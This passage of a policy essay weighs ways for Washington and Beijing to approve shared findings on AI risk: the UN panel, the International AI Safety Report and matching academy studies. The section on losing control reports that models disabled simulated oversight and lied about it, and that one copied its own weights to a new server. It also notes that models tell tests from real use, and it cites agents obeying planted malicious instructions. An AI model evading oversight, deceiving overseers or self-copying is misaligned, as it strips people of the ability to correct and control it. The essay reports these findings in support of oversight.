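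The United States would be even less likely to approve that assessment than the UN's. Lovelace objected to the UN panel partly because authoritarian governments might influence it, and the objection would be much stronger against a Chinese-led body in Shanghai. The organisation could still affect the UN panel indirectly. If Beijing pursued its development aims through the Shanghai body, it might press less hard for capacity-building to dominate the panel's work, which would leave more room for questions about risk. It might equally lose interest in the panel and send its money and best experts to its own body.

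China's support for the UN doesn't show that it would approve the panel's findings either. A government can favour a venue because it expects to have influence there. China and the developing countries would probably devote most of an Assembly resolution to unequal access to AI, and control might get a single paragraph.

### Whether American refusal rules the panel out

The simplest argument against the panel is that a text needs both governments' signatures, and the United States voted against creating the panel. Washington would have to explain why it was endorsing the work of a body it had called an overreach, so even an official who agreed with every word about AI agents would have a reason to refuse. On this view, US unwillingness rules out the panel whatever its other merits.

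This argument is sound for any text that carries the UN's name. An approval step inside the panel is even less likely, because the co-chairs oppose it too. At the launch, Bengio cited the "political wrangling around the executive summary of the IPCC" as an example of how evidence suffers when negotiators mix it with preferences. He said people who had seen that process had advised the panel to keep the science separate. Adding an approval step would probably take a new Assembly resolution, which would have to override the objections of the scientists as well as the United States.

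But American opposition to the panel is weak evidence about what Washington thinks of the findings. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the United States would refuse to endorse a UN text 95% of the time if it privately accepted the finding and 99% of the time if it rejected it. A refusal should then lower someone's estimate that Washington accepted the finding only from 50% to about 49%. The refusal is almost entirely about the venue, so the same officials might sign the same sentence somewhere else.

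The panel could therefore supply text that others later adopt. A bilateral group could use the sentence on control as its first draft without naming the source. Ressa said at the launch that the report was "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila" because it did not prescribe policy. The emissions table that shaped the Bali climate talks is a precedent for unapproved text reaching negotiators, but not for governments accepting it.

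Borrowing the text would save time, because the negotiators would start from a sentence that scientists from 37 countries had broadly accepted and that already existed in Chinese. It would also make the draft harder to weaken without anyone noticing, unless the governments hid the source from the public to spare Washington embarrassment.

Each side would still renegotiate the wording. American negotiators might question starting from a UN sentence, and Chinese negotiators might want to include the paragraphs on unequal access. The panel would not take part in the talks and would have no right to object if "are lacking" became "could be improved". Its members could publish a correction, as any scientist could, but by then both governments would have signed.

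## Government approval added to the International AI Safety Report

If governments negotiated over the International AI Safety Report, its authors could attend and defend the text. The UN panel's members could not do that if Washington and Beijing borrowed one of their sentences. The report is also not a UN document, so an American official could endorse it without contradicting the February vote. It has come out every year since 2024, and a Chinese nominee is among its draft reviewers. But no government has approved its wording, and its chair, Yoshua Bengio, has criticised the wrangling over the IPCC's summaries.

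### Who writes and who comments

The report began at a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Thirty countries agreed there to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks of the most advanced AI, and Britain, as host, commissioned Bengio to lead the work. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the founding rules. The chair decides the scope, picks the writers and has the last word on the text, which may not recommend policy. The UK government said the rules drew on best practice at bodies such as the IPCC, but they did not include government approval, the IPCC's best-known practice.

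More than thirty people wrote the second edition (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). Outside specialists reviewed early drafts, and then a group of senior researchers, companies, civil society organisations and the Expert Advisory Panel reviewed a consolidated draft. Governments, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominate the panel's members. Staff at Britain's AI Security Institute and at Mila, a Quebec research institute that Bengio advises, run the secretariat.

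The advisory panel can comment on the text but cannot change it. Under the founding rules, its members meet at least twice for each edition and see a near-final version. The chair seeks consensus and decides if the members cannot agree. A member who still disagrees can have the disagreement printed in a footnote or an appendix, but no member can block a sentence, delay publication or choose a writer. Those rules formally covered only the first two publications, but the overview in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), last updated in July 2025, still allows members to have their dissent printed.

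Governments have nominated different kinds of people. The July 2025 membership list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* includes France's national AI coordinator, Canada's chief science adviser and, for Japan, a senior executive at Sony. China nominated Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the United States nominated Abby Warren, a deputy general counsel at the Commerce Department. A government lawyer is used to clearing wording for a department. A professor can judge the science but would need instructions from a ministry before agreeing to wording on China's behalf, so China would probably have to send someone else to an approval session, either in place of Zeng or with him.

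### Three publications and two updates

| Publication | Date | Time taken | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | Six months from the summit | Entitled to a panel seat | Entitled to a panel seat |
| First full edition | 29 January 2025 | Eight more months | Commerce Department took part | Zeng Yi took part |
| Second edition | 3 February 2026 | Twelve more months | Absent from the list of countries | On the list of countries |

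The founding rules called for the first full edition by the end of 2024, and it came out about a month late. The writers planned the second edition from February to July 2025 and then had about seven months to write and revise it. They used evidence published before December 2025, so the newest studies were about two months old at publication. The UN panel's figures were about one month old at its launch, but that panel wrote in a hurry and made mistakes.

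The report's writers found a yearly report too slow and published two shorter updates between the editions, the first in October 2025. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an interview published at the launch of the second edition, quotes them as arguing that the field was "advancing far too fast for a single annual report". The updates complicate any approval step, because the writers could revise a sentence in October that a government had approved in March.

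### The American withdrawal

When the second edition came out, press reports said that the United States had declined to back it, and the lists of countries on the advisory panel support those reports. In July 2025, 30 countries had seats on the panel, including the United States, although Australia and the Philippines had not yet named anyone. The edition published seven months later listed 29, with only the United States missing. Bengio confirmed to a journalist that American officials had given feedback on earlier versions and then declined to sign the final one. The Commerce Department did not respond to the journalist's request for comment.

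"Sign" is misleading here because no country signs the report. According to its disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported its development. US officials commented on the drafts, but the United States withheld its name from the list of countries with a nominee. China's nominee could also comment, and China allowed its name to appear on the list.

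Washington has not explained why it withdrew. The most likely reason is a general retreat from international bodies, since it had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January and voted against the members of the UN panel nine days after the report's launch. American officials had drafts of the report to read before they withdrew, but had none before the UN vote, so their refusal is slightly stronger evidence than that vote of an objection to content, though still weak.

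In June, the Trump administration issued an executive order and a presidential memorandum on AI security that emphasized testing frontier models and risks to critical infrastructure (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). The administration might therefore approve a few sentences about cyberattacks, even if it would not endorse a report covering jobs and human autonomy.

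### How Chinese readers received it

Chinese official coverage was friendly and selective. *Experts examine AI's potential risks* (Xu, 2026) is a China Daily report on a seminar in Washington about the second edition. It emphasises China's place among the contributors, its 24.2% share of notable AI models in 2024, the progress of its open models, and the government's framework for managing AI risk. It mentions neither loss of control nor the American absence.

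Xu also writes that more than thirty countries and international organisations "nominated or supported" the hundred or so experts who contributed, but governments nominated only the advisory panel, and the chair appointed the writers. The organisers' launch press release, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026), adds to the confusion by describing the report as "backed by" the advisory panel. According to the report, the panel "provided technical feedback only". If an approval step were added, officials would have to keep the approved sentences visibly separate from the rest, or readers would assume that governments had approved everything.

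Xiao, deputy director of the Tsinghua security centre, goes further than China Daily and proposes that the renewed US-China dialogue use the report's three categories of risk: misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks. A Chinese scholar close to policy debates could therefore use the report to propose a structure for official talks without any government approving it first.

Xiao does narrow one category, though, to "misuse by nonstate actors". Bengio and colleagues write about malicious use in general and say that state-associated attackers are using AI in their operations. Bengio gave Transformer the example of attackers, allegedly a Chinese state-sponsored group, who used Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code in late 2025. A Chinese delegate would probably prefer Xiao's wording. An American delegate might not resist much, because Treasury Secretary Bessent has also spoken of non-state actors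 and Washington has its own cyber forces. The two governments could then agree to drop a well-supported finding, and only the report's authors would have a reason to object.

Chinese state media print strong warnings about AI. In July, Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quoted Bengio, co-chair of the UN panel, saying that science cannot guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. Quoting him does not commit Beijing to anything, but it suggests that the subject is not taboo.

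### What the second edition says about losing control

Bengio and colleagues count a situation as loss of control only if regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. They judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause it but were improving in relevant areas. The July break-in at Hugging Face does not meet this definition, because people contained the agents. According to Xiao, an open model made by the Chinese company Z.ai helped them do so.

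The International AI Safety Report identifies three conditions that would have to coincide for humans to lose control of an AI system. The system would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability harmfully, and a deployment that gave it the access and opportunity to do so. Most of the evidence comes from laboratory experiments. Models that researchers had told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. In at least one study, a model copied what it took to be its own code and weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) to a new server. But models could not reliably complete other steps in copying themselves, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent computing power.

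Some experts consider human extinction a plausible outcome, while others think that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The International AI Safety Report attributes this disagreement to differing expectations about what AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and how people will deploy them.

Governments might find a statement that experts disagree easier to approve than a flat warning, because a delegate can accept it without taking a side. But a government could also weaken a finding it disliked by asking to add "experts disagree", and the writers could hardly call the addition false, since some expert usually does. The founding rules give the writers a defence, because reports must say where experts agree and, where they disagree, explain why. A delegate who wanted the phrase would have to specify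 what the experts disagree about and why.

Some of the text also became outdated quickly. The International AI Safety Report said that models showing these behaviours typically failed in basic ways or got caught. Five months after publication, agents broke into Hugging Face. They were caught, so the sentence is still technically true, but nobody would write it the same way now. If two governments had approved it in the spring, each could have cited a signed text against the revision.

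### A design for the approval step

The report's founding rules provide no approval stage, so any design has to adapt other bodies' procedures. The most important choice is to publish first and seek approval afterwards. Bengio's team would release the full edition and its executive summary as it does now, and governments would then negotiate a separate joint summary. This would keep the independent text intact and let anyone compare the two. But governments would have less reason to take part, since the findings they disliked would already be public.

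The joint summary should be shorter than the second edition's three-page executive summary. Twenty sentences on misuse and malfunctions would be enough, each citing the section that supports it. Each sentence should also state the conditions under which it holds. According to the launch press release, AI can complete some programming tasks that take a person multiple hours, but the report's figure for tasks that agents complete reliably is about half an hour. Both can be true if agents finish the longer tasks only some of the time. Unless the sentence gave the success rate, a government could choose whichever number suited it.

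About six weeks seems feasible, with four for written comments, one for the authors to redraft and one for the session. Translation need not add much time. The update record in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) shows that summaries in Chinese and four other languages were added under three weeks after the first full edition. Had the second edition gone through this process, governments would have signed in mid-March, when its newest evidence was about three and a half months old.

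Approval becomes much less likely when more governments must agree. Suppose each government is equally likely to draw its line at any of the five wordings in the earlier invented example, independently of the others. Each then has a 60% chance of accepting a wording that the scientists can sign. The chance that both Washington and Beijing would accept one is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%.

| Rule | Chance that the finding survives at step 3 or above | Could it pass without Washington or Beijing? |
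|---|---|---|
| The United States and China both agree | 36% | No |
| All thirty governments agree | Almost none | No |
| Two-thirds of the thirty agree | 29% | Yes |
| Two-thirds agree, including the United States and China | 14% | No |

The table underestimates the chance that a large group will agree, because governments' positions are not random. After talking to the authors, 195 governments have approved strong sentences about the climate. Even so, approval by thirty governments would have to add a lot of legitimacy to be worth the extra difficulty.

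The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), written before states settled the UN panel's terms, proposes that a council approve the final report by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds majority. The council could also amend the text, but each amendment would need two-thirds as well. The amendment rule is the more useful of the two, because objectors would need the votes of twenty governments out of thirty to change a sentence.

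The Oxford rule does not work for two governments, because two-thirds of two means both, and a government that lost every vote on amendments could still refuse to approve the whole text. Approving each sentence separately would reduce that leverage, since the United States could reject one sentence without holding up the other nineteen. All thirty governments could comment on the draft, as they do now, and add their names to any sentence, but a sentence would count as jointly approved only if the United States and China both accepted it. France or India might resent having less power over the text than two countries, one of which has left the list, but they would keep all their current powers and could still approve sentences that the United States or China refused.

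The authors should keep their veto over new wording, which follows from the chair's existing right to the last word. They also need protection against deletions, the weak point in the IPCC's procedure. Any sentence that a government declined would stay in the joint summary, in a separate list showing who had declined it. Beijing or Washington could still bargain over the wording, but neither could quietly remove a finding.

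Bengio should probably not exercise this veto alone. Speaking as a researcher and not as chair, he told Transformer that an international agreement on AI is in countries' rational interest. American officials who oppose global regulation would not readily accept him as the only judge of what the evidence supports. Instead, the chair, the two lead writers and one senior adviser each from an American and a Chinese university could decide by majority. The second edition had suitable candidates for the adviser roles, including Stuart Russell at Berkeley and Andrew Yao at Tsinghua.

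A government that attaches a reservation to a sentence should count as not having approved it. Otherwise it could get credit for approving the sentence while remaining free to deny it. Scientists should keep the right to dissent in footnotes, which the founding rules gave to members of the advisory panel. Each approval should lapse when the next edition appears, and the shorter updates should need no approval. Otherwise governments might defend old sentences against new evidence, as the Soviet negotiators did after 1958.

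### What the existing report offers

The report already has a secretariat, a website, a yearly cycle and a panel that includes a Chinese nominee. Its procedures can be changed without a treaty or a UN vote. According to the UK government, the chair and the advisory panel agreed on them between themselves, and the founding rules call for a review before later editions.

This route could be the quickest. If the yearly pattern holds, the third edition will appear in about February 2027. Approval would come after publication, so governments could in principle sign a joint summary in late March, whereas the fastest version of a bilateral expert group would report in June. But the United States would have to rejoin the panel first, and the chair and the panel would have to change the rules over the winter, so the 2028 edition is a more realistic target.

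The authorship is less balanced than the list of countries suggests. Nine of the second edition's core writers and writing group work at American universities, and one, Kwan Yee Ng of the safety organisation Concordia AI, works at a Chinese institution. The companies that reviewed the draft include OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and IBM but no Chinese developer. If a government's comments are more likely to succeed when some of the authors work in its country, as they were at the IPCC, American comments would have an advantage over Chinese ones, even though the American government has withdrawn. Beijing could reasonably ask for more Chinese writers before approving anything, and the chair could appoint them without anyone's permission.

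### Independence, hosting and duplication

The main argument against an approval step is that it would endanger the report's independence, the quality that makes the report worth approving. The UK government could say of the first full edition that neither industry nor governments had influenced its content. Publishing the report before the approval step would prevent delegates from changing the text, but writers who knew that Washington and Beijing would go through the findings in March might still soften them in January to improve the chances of a signature. This would leave no trace, because no earlier draft would contain the stronger wording.

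British hosting is a smaller problem. The UK government took on the secretariat "until a suitable long-term international home is agreed", the second edition is still Crown copyright, and the report's staff work in London and Montreal. Britain and Canada are American allies, and Britain has joined the American agreement on AI supply chains. Chinese officials tolerate this in a report that commits them to nothing, but they would care more about who kept the master text if they had to approve it. Xiao recommends third countries for meetings between Chinese and American researchers. Geneva would be an obvious place for an approval session, since Switzerland has a seat on the advisory panel and the city hosted the 1958 meeting of experts and the 2024 AI talks.

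The report also overlaps with the work of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the UN panel. Two of the report's senior advisers, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are members of the UN panel, and the UN's technology envoy had a seat on the report's advisory panel. Bengio and colleagues limited the report's second edition to the newest risks, partly to avoid duplication, and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm. The report and the UN panel both still cover loss of control.

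That overlap could help a reluctant delegate. The safety report judged that current systems lack the capabilities to cause loss of control, and the UN panel judged that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. The two judgements are compatible, since the first is about today's systems and the second is about safeguards for more autonomous ones. But a delegate who wanted a mild text could cite the first as a reason to tone down the second, and could attribute both to Bengio.

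Bengio may be the largest obstacle. He has the final say on the report's wording, and at the UN panel's launch he argued for keeping political negotiation out of the science. A separate joint summary might meet his objection, because negotiators would not change the text his team published. If he still refused, governments could wait for a new chair or write the summary without the authors, though writing it without them would lose the main advantage of this route.

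### Whether commenting is enough

Governments already get much of what an approval step would offer. They can question the authors about drafts, and their officials learn the subject in the process. In Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’: Global AI safety report highlights risks* (2025), Ireland's nominee, Ciarán Seoighe, described his role as a conduit for his country's AI experts. Panel members are also expected to promote the findings at home. Australia's industry department, which did not approve the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, has published a page that names the country's panel member and summarises the findings. The United States was able to comment on drafts of the second edition and then left without any obligation.

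This objection is right for most of the report. Xiao could borrow its categories without government approval, and a ministry can read the chapter on how AI agents fail. Approval adds something only where the two governments are likely to dispute a fact later, such as whether testing before release can be trusted. The second edition warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities may go undetected. If Washington and Beijing exchange testing methods, as Bessent expects, each will sooner or later receive reassuring results from the other. A government that had approved that warning could not easily present such results as proof that its own companies' models were safe.

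## Matching studies by the American and Chinese academies

Adding an approval step to the International AI Safety Report would require the United States to rejoin a panel it has left and Bengio to accept negotiation over his team's findings. The American and Chinese science academies could avoid both problems by each writing a report on the same questions. The two governments would then need to approve only a few pages listing the findings that appear in both reports. Neither government has proposed this.

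### How a paired study would run

The academies would start with a protocol that fixed the questions, the meaning of disputed terms in both languages, the cut-off date for evidence and a scale for stating confidence. An obvious model is the climate panel's scale, on which "likely" means a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. The protocol should give the numbers beside the words, because the Chinese translation of "likely" may sound stronger or weaker than the English word.

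Each academy would then choose its own authors and write its own report. The two sides would exchange drafts and comment on them, but neither could change the other's text. Finally, a few authors from each side would compare the reports and write the joint note. Here is how they might treat three invented findings.

| Finding | American report | Chinese report | Joint note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current tests can miss an ability that a model hides | Very likely | Likely | Both judge this at least likely |
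| Agents with more freedom are harder to stop | Likely | Likely | Both judge this likely |
| Current safeguards will fail on agents released in the next two years | Likely | Too little evidence to judge | No agreed finding, with each side's reasons |

In the first row, the note uses the weaker judgement, as a jointly negotiated sentence would. But "very likely" remains in the American report, so readers can see the stronger judgement that the note omits.

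Two separate reports that agree are also better evidence than one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an academy has an 80% chance of concluding that present control methods are unreliable if they are, and a 30% chance if they are not. A reader who starts out 50% confident that the methods are unreliable should be 73% confident after one such report, and 88% confident if a second academy independently reaches the same conclusion. In practice the second report would add less, because both committees would read many of the same papers, and less still if they exchanged drafts before settling their conclusions.

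### The American academies

The American report would come from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, private nonprofit bodies that work under a charter Congress granted in 1863. *Services to United States Government*, a section of the U.S. Code, requires the academy to report on "any subject of science or art" when the government asks, with the government paying only the actual expenses. Federal agencies commission many of the studies, sometimes because Congress has told them to, and private sponsors can pay for others.

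Sponsors have the most influence at the start of an academy study. According to the academies' own account, reproduced by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA 2016), sponsors help to set the task, duration and cost. The academies then choose a committee, which gathers evidence, deliberates in private and sends its draft for review. The U.S. Code's *Requirements relating to National Academy of Sciences* forbids an agency to use advice from a commissioned academy committee that federal officials managed or controlled, so Washington could help to write the protocol but would then have to leave the committee independent in order to use its work.

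The same law requires the academy to name its committee members and let the public comment on them. The academy must also open evidence sessions to the public unless they would reveal protected material. An AI company could therefore describe an incident in a closed session, but the academies cannot make it do so.

According to the National Academies' *Principles and practices that guide our work*, outside experts who are anonymous to the committee review the draft, and a monitor judges whether the committee has answered their comments. The sponsor does not see the report until the review ends, and drafts stay confidential even after the report is published.

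That rule conflicts with the exchange of drafts in the protocol. The academies could avoid the conflict by inviting individual Chinese scientists to review the draft under the same secrecy, but those reviewers could not discuss it with their own side's committee. More simply, the academies could exchange finished reports and publish their comments as replies. They would catch fewer mistakes before publication, but their conclusions would be more independent. Either way, outsiders could not check how much the American text had softened between draft and publication, as they can with the climate panel's reports.

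The academies also refuse work that calls for value judgements or for which there is too little evidence. They might therefore refuse to study whether people will lose control of AI systems that nobody has built yet. They could more easily study how well present safeguards work.

In 2012 the National Academies said a study typically took six to 18 months, or less if it was urgent. They do not revise a published report when the science changes, though they may begin a new one. This practice would at least prevent a dispute like the one in 1959 over whether to reopen an agreed text.

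### The Chinese academies

China has two national academies that could write its report. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, founded in 1949, runs more than a hundred research institutes. The Chinese Academy of Engineering, founded in 1994, is a body of elected members without laboratories of its own. Both answer to the State Council, China's cabinet, and advise it. In 2015 Beijing included both in its first group of 25 national "high-end think tanks", which advise the leadership on policy.

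In 2015 China's engineering academy began a study of "AI 2.0", led by the computer scientist Pan Yunhe. The study was mainly about how China should develop AI, and its proposals fed into the national AI plan that the State Council issued in July 2017. American academies cannot count on their advice reaching the government so quickly.

Because the Chinese academies are part of the state, they have no legal protection like the American rule against official control. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes a similar situation in Chinese universities, where presidents are generally Communist Party officials and research priorities follow national objectives. Academics there are also a main channel for new policy ideas to reach the leadership. The China Focus essay *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*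 (2026) notes that Western researchers have to ask whether a Chinese co-author is giving independent analysis or a state message.

How frank a Chinese academy could be probably depends on the subject. Chinese scientists speak bluntly about loss of control. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences telling an American audience that there is no practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough. It also quotes Xi Jinping calling in July for measures "to forestall loss of control". MIRI, an American research institute that campaigns for international limits on AI, picked statements that support its case, but nobody seems to have punished the scientists for theirs. A Chinese academy could probably publish a frank chapter on AI agents, but it is much less likely to publish one on state-backed hackers or surveillance.

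If the Chinese academy had been told what to conclude, its agreement with the American report would add no evidence, and the reader in the earlier example should stay at 73%. A finding that was awkward for Beijing, such as one about the safeguards on Chinese open models, would be more persuasive.

### What the governments would approve

Neither report would count as government approval by itself. The American report would come from a private body that officials may not control. Chinese officials might well clear the Chinese report before publication, but outsiders would not know, and Beijing could still describe it as the work of scholars.

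The two governments would therefore have to sign the joint note. The United States has no set procedure for this. A cabinet secretary could sign, most plausibly Bessent, who leads the AI dialogue, but a later administration could drop the commitment. China's State Council could authorise a vice-premier or a ministry to sign. Both governments should sign after the two reports are public, partly because American law requires officials to stay out of the writing.

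If every sentence in the note had to cite a passage in each report, the governments could accept or refuse a sentence but could not rewrite it. That is stricter than the climate panel's procedure, in which delegates spend days negotiating the wording. It would also make refusal more likely, since neither side could soften the wording to win the other's approval. Even if the governments refused the note, two complete reports would remain in print, whereas if they rejected a bilateral expert group's text, there might be nothing to publish.

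### What the academies have done together

The American academy's Committee on International Security and Arms Control has met Chinese scientists since 1988 to discuss nuclear weapons. In 2008 it and its counterpart, the Chinese Scientists Group on Arms Control, published an English-Chinese glossary of about 1,000 nuclear security terms. The talks had continued through several periods of poor relations between the two governments. The scientists could probably finish the glossary because agreeing on vocabulary did not require them to judge either country's weapons.

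In June 2005, before the G8 summit in Scotland, eleven science academies, including those of the United States and China, signed a joint statement that the science of climate change was clear enough to justify prompt action by governments. By then the Bush administration had rejected the Kyoto Protocol, and China had no emissions target under it. The statement, which was a few pages long and needed no government's approval, went further than either government.

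The third precedent is less encouraging. In December 2015 the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the American academies of sciences and medicine and Britain's Royal Society held a summit on human gene editing in Washington. Its organising committee said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with edited embryos until the safety questions were settled and there was broad social agreement. Three years later He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced that he had done so, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. The academies hosted the summit, but the statement was the committee's own and had no legal force in either country.

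American and Chinese academies have also written reports through joint committees, such as *The Power of Renewables* (2010), on clean electricity in the two countries. None of these projects had each side answer the same questions separately and then compare results. But the academies have experience with each part of this design, and the glossary is the best model for its first step.

### Forty-one days in 2025

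In the summer of 2025 the EPA moved to rescind its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, the legal basis for much American climate regulation. On 7 August the US National Academies announced a study of the evidence gathered since 2009 (Lowry 2025, *National Academies Launch Fast-Track Review of Latest Evidence*). They published it 41 days later, on 17 September, five days before the EPA's deadline for public comments. In that time the study committee considered more than 200 public comments and sent its draft to more than a dozen reviewers.

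No agency had asked for the study, and the National Academies paid for it from two of their endowments. Inside Climate News' *National Academies Will Review Endangerment Finding Science* called the decision to self-fund a departure from their usual practice. The 137-page report found the evidence of harm to be "beyond scientific dispute", according to Bloomberg Government's *US Science Panel Says Greenhouse Gas Dangers 'Beyond Dispute'* (2025).

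It would be hard to produce an AI assessment as quickly. The climate committee was updating an earlier answer and could draw on sixteen years of peer-reviewed work and several large assessments. Much of the evidence on AI agents is only months old or held inside companies. The UN panel took about as long as the climate committee to write its AI report, and it made careless mistakes.

Republican leaders in the US government have opposed the academies' climate work. *National Academies Report Affirms Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (Zhang, 2025) reports that James Comer, the Republican chair of the House oversight committee, called the decision to do the study "a blatant partisan act". On 19 July 2026, Trump ordered officials to investigate the academies over their climate work, according to *Trump Debarment Threat Calls For Targeted Defense Plan* (Callen and Robbins, 2026). The academies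 could be debarred, which would cut them off from new federal contracts and grants. The matter was still open in late September, when *A dispute involving the National Academies* (Federal News Network, 2026) reported a lawyer's concern that such cases are more complicated when the president appears to have reached a conclusion.

Zhang (2026), in *Report Shows National Academies Spending Drop as Trump Threatens Funding*, reports that the operating arm of the US National Academies lost more than 50 federal contracts and cut its staff from 1,200 to 1,000. Federal money made up nearly half of the academies' revenue in 2024, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). Randy Schekman, who chairs one of their current studies, told Zhang that the leadership had kept a low profile to avoid provoking the administration. If so, a committee might soften a finding without being asked by anyone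 in government. But the academies also refused a request from several attorneys general to remove a climate chapter from their website.

### AI work that could feed the reports

Neither academy has published a consensus study of loss of control. The closest American work is a paper on AI and cyberattacks that the National Academies released in June 2026, paid for by a family fund. *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* (Galvin, 2026) reports the paper's forecast that AI will help attackers in the near term and possibly defenders later. The paper is a rapid expert consultation, a format that the National Academies use for urgent, narrow questions and that carries no consensus findings. A joint note could not rest on such a paper, because there would be no collective judgement to compare.

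The National Academies have also begun a consensus study of biological threats designed with AI. Their Standing Committee on Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Emerging Impacts, which was still forming when they described it, will be able to choose its own topics for consensus studies. It could therefore propose the American study in a pair without waiting for an agency to request one.

Chinese material is plentiful but comes mostly from outside the academies. In September 2025 China's cybersecurity authorities issued version 2.0 of their AI Safety Governance Framework, which lists loss of human control among the risks that developers should guard against. In July that year Shanghai AI Laboratory published tests of 18 models for dangers such as self-replication, deception and help with cyberattacks. It sorted the results into green, yellow and red zones and put none of the models in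 red. Singer and colleagues name two other Chinese institutions that test models, but warn that the quality of these evaluations is sometimes unclear.

In September 2025, CAISI, the U.S. Commerce Department's AI testing office, evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It found that agents running on one of them were on average 12 times as likely as agents running on leading American models to obey malicious instructions planted where the agents would encounter them. A Chinese academy would object to that comparison, much as governments meeting in Berlin objected to graphs that sorted countries by income. The test is more useful than the comparison because testers in both countries could run it under a shared procedure, as a bilateral expert group might.

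### Private talks and "AI safety in parallel"

People who could draft the protocol already know one another. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) counts 14 rounds of private talks on AI and security between Brookings and Tsinghua University since October 2019. The two institutions have produced three reports on terminology. Their glossary, last updated in January 2026 according to China Focus, gives an American and a Chinese definition of each term side by side. Both committees in a paired study would need to use the same definitions, at least for the terms in the study's questions, so the glossary is a good list of the terms they still need to agree on.

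A separate series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, has held five meetings since October 2023. At the March 2024 meeting in Beijing, participants agreed on five "red lines" that AI should not cross, including copying itself without human permission. Some of them advise their governments, but the signatories attended as individuals. The statement also does not judge how close present systems are to crossing those lines, which an assessment would have to do.

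The proposal that sounds most like a paired study is "AI safety in parallel", from *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026), but it does not call for the two countries to write matching assessments or for governments to approve any findings. Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, thinks each country will reduce AI risks for its own reasons and in its own way, and that binding agreements are probably out of reach for now. He thinks the two can usefully share information about emerging threats and ways to test for them, and learn how the other side handles risk.

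Sheehan's argument still applies to the academies. He says that dialogue should build confidence in the other side's understanding, because trust in its intentions is unrealistic. If a Chinese official says that Beijing takes a risk seriously, the Americans cannot take his word for it, but a detailed conversation often shows whether anyone has thought the problem through. A 100-page Chinese report on controlling AI agents would show this better than a meeting, even if no government signed anything.

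Sheehan also warns that a method for detecting a dangerous ability can be close to a method for building it. He would share a technique that made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable. The academies would face the same choice about how much of their test procedures to publish, since anyone could read their reports.

### Whether the new Congress could commission a study

The Congress that takes office in January 2027 could pass a law requiring an agency to commission the American report, which is how Congress usually forces a study that an administration does not want. Trump would have to sign the law or Congress would have to override his veto, so the requirement would have the best chance in a bill he needed, such as the annual defence bill, which usually passes in December. If that bill passed in December 2027 and the agency took three months to sign a contract, a study of the usual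 length would finish between September 2028 and September 2029.

Congress has weaker tools that work faster. A committee can put a request in the report that accompanies a spending bill, and agencies often follow these requests although they have no legal force. House Republicans have used such a report to criticise the academies. According to Zhang's 2025 article, their text on health research urged agencies to "consider alternative means for obtaining objective scientific review". A friendlier committee could instead encourage agencies to use the academies, but no request would get the academies a contract if the administration debarred them.

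There is some interest in Congress in working with Chinese scientists. In April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders held a public meeting at the Capitol where two Chinese scholars, Zeng Yi and Xue Lan of Tsinghua, and two Western scholars warned that assessments may be underestimating the risk of uncontrollable AI, according to *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026) from Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance. But Sanders is one senator, and Congress may spend more time on chip controls. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported that analysts saw "shifting political dynamics in Washington" as one test of the improved relations with Beijing.

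The American academies do not need Congress to begin a study. They could pay for it themselves or find a foundation to fund it, and start within weeks, as they did in 2025. A formal request from Congress might make it easier for Beijing to assign its own academy. Congress could also pass a resolution endorsing a finding without the president, but Beijing conducts its AI dialogue with the administration and would hardly accept a resolution in place of a cabinet secretary's signature.

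### If the two reports disagree

The American and Chinese academies might produce reports that contradict each other, leaving the governments no closer to agreement. Two American reports conflicted in this way in 2025. Shortly before the American academies' climate report, the Department of Energy published one by five authors whom Energy Secretary Chris Wright had picked and who had all expressed doubts about mainstream climate assessments. They wrote that warming "appears to be less damaging economically than commonly believed". Politicians could cite whichever report they preferred.

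The two reports, however, addressed slightly different questions. The academies asked whether emissions endanger health and welfare, while the sentence from the Energy Department report concerned the size of the economic damage. Warming could be harmful and still do less economic damage than many people think. A common protocol would have removed some of the apparent conflict. The rest came from the choice of authors and evidence, which a protocol could also address by requiring each academy to include people who disagree with one another.

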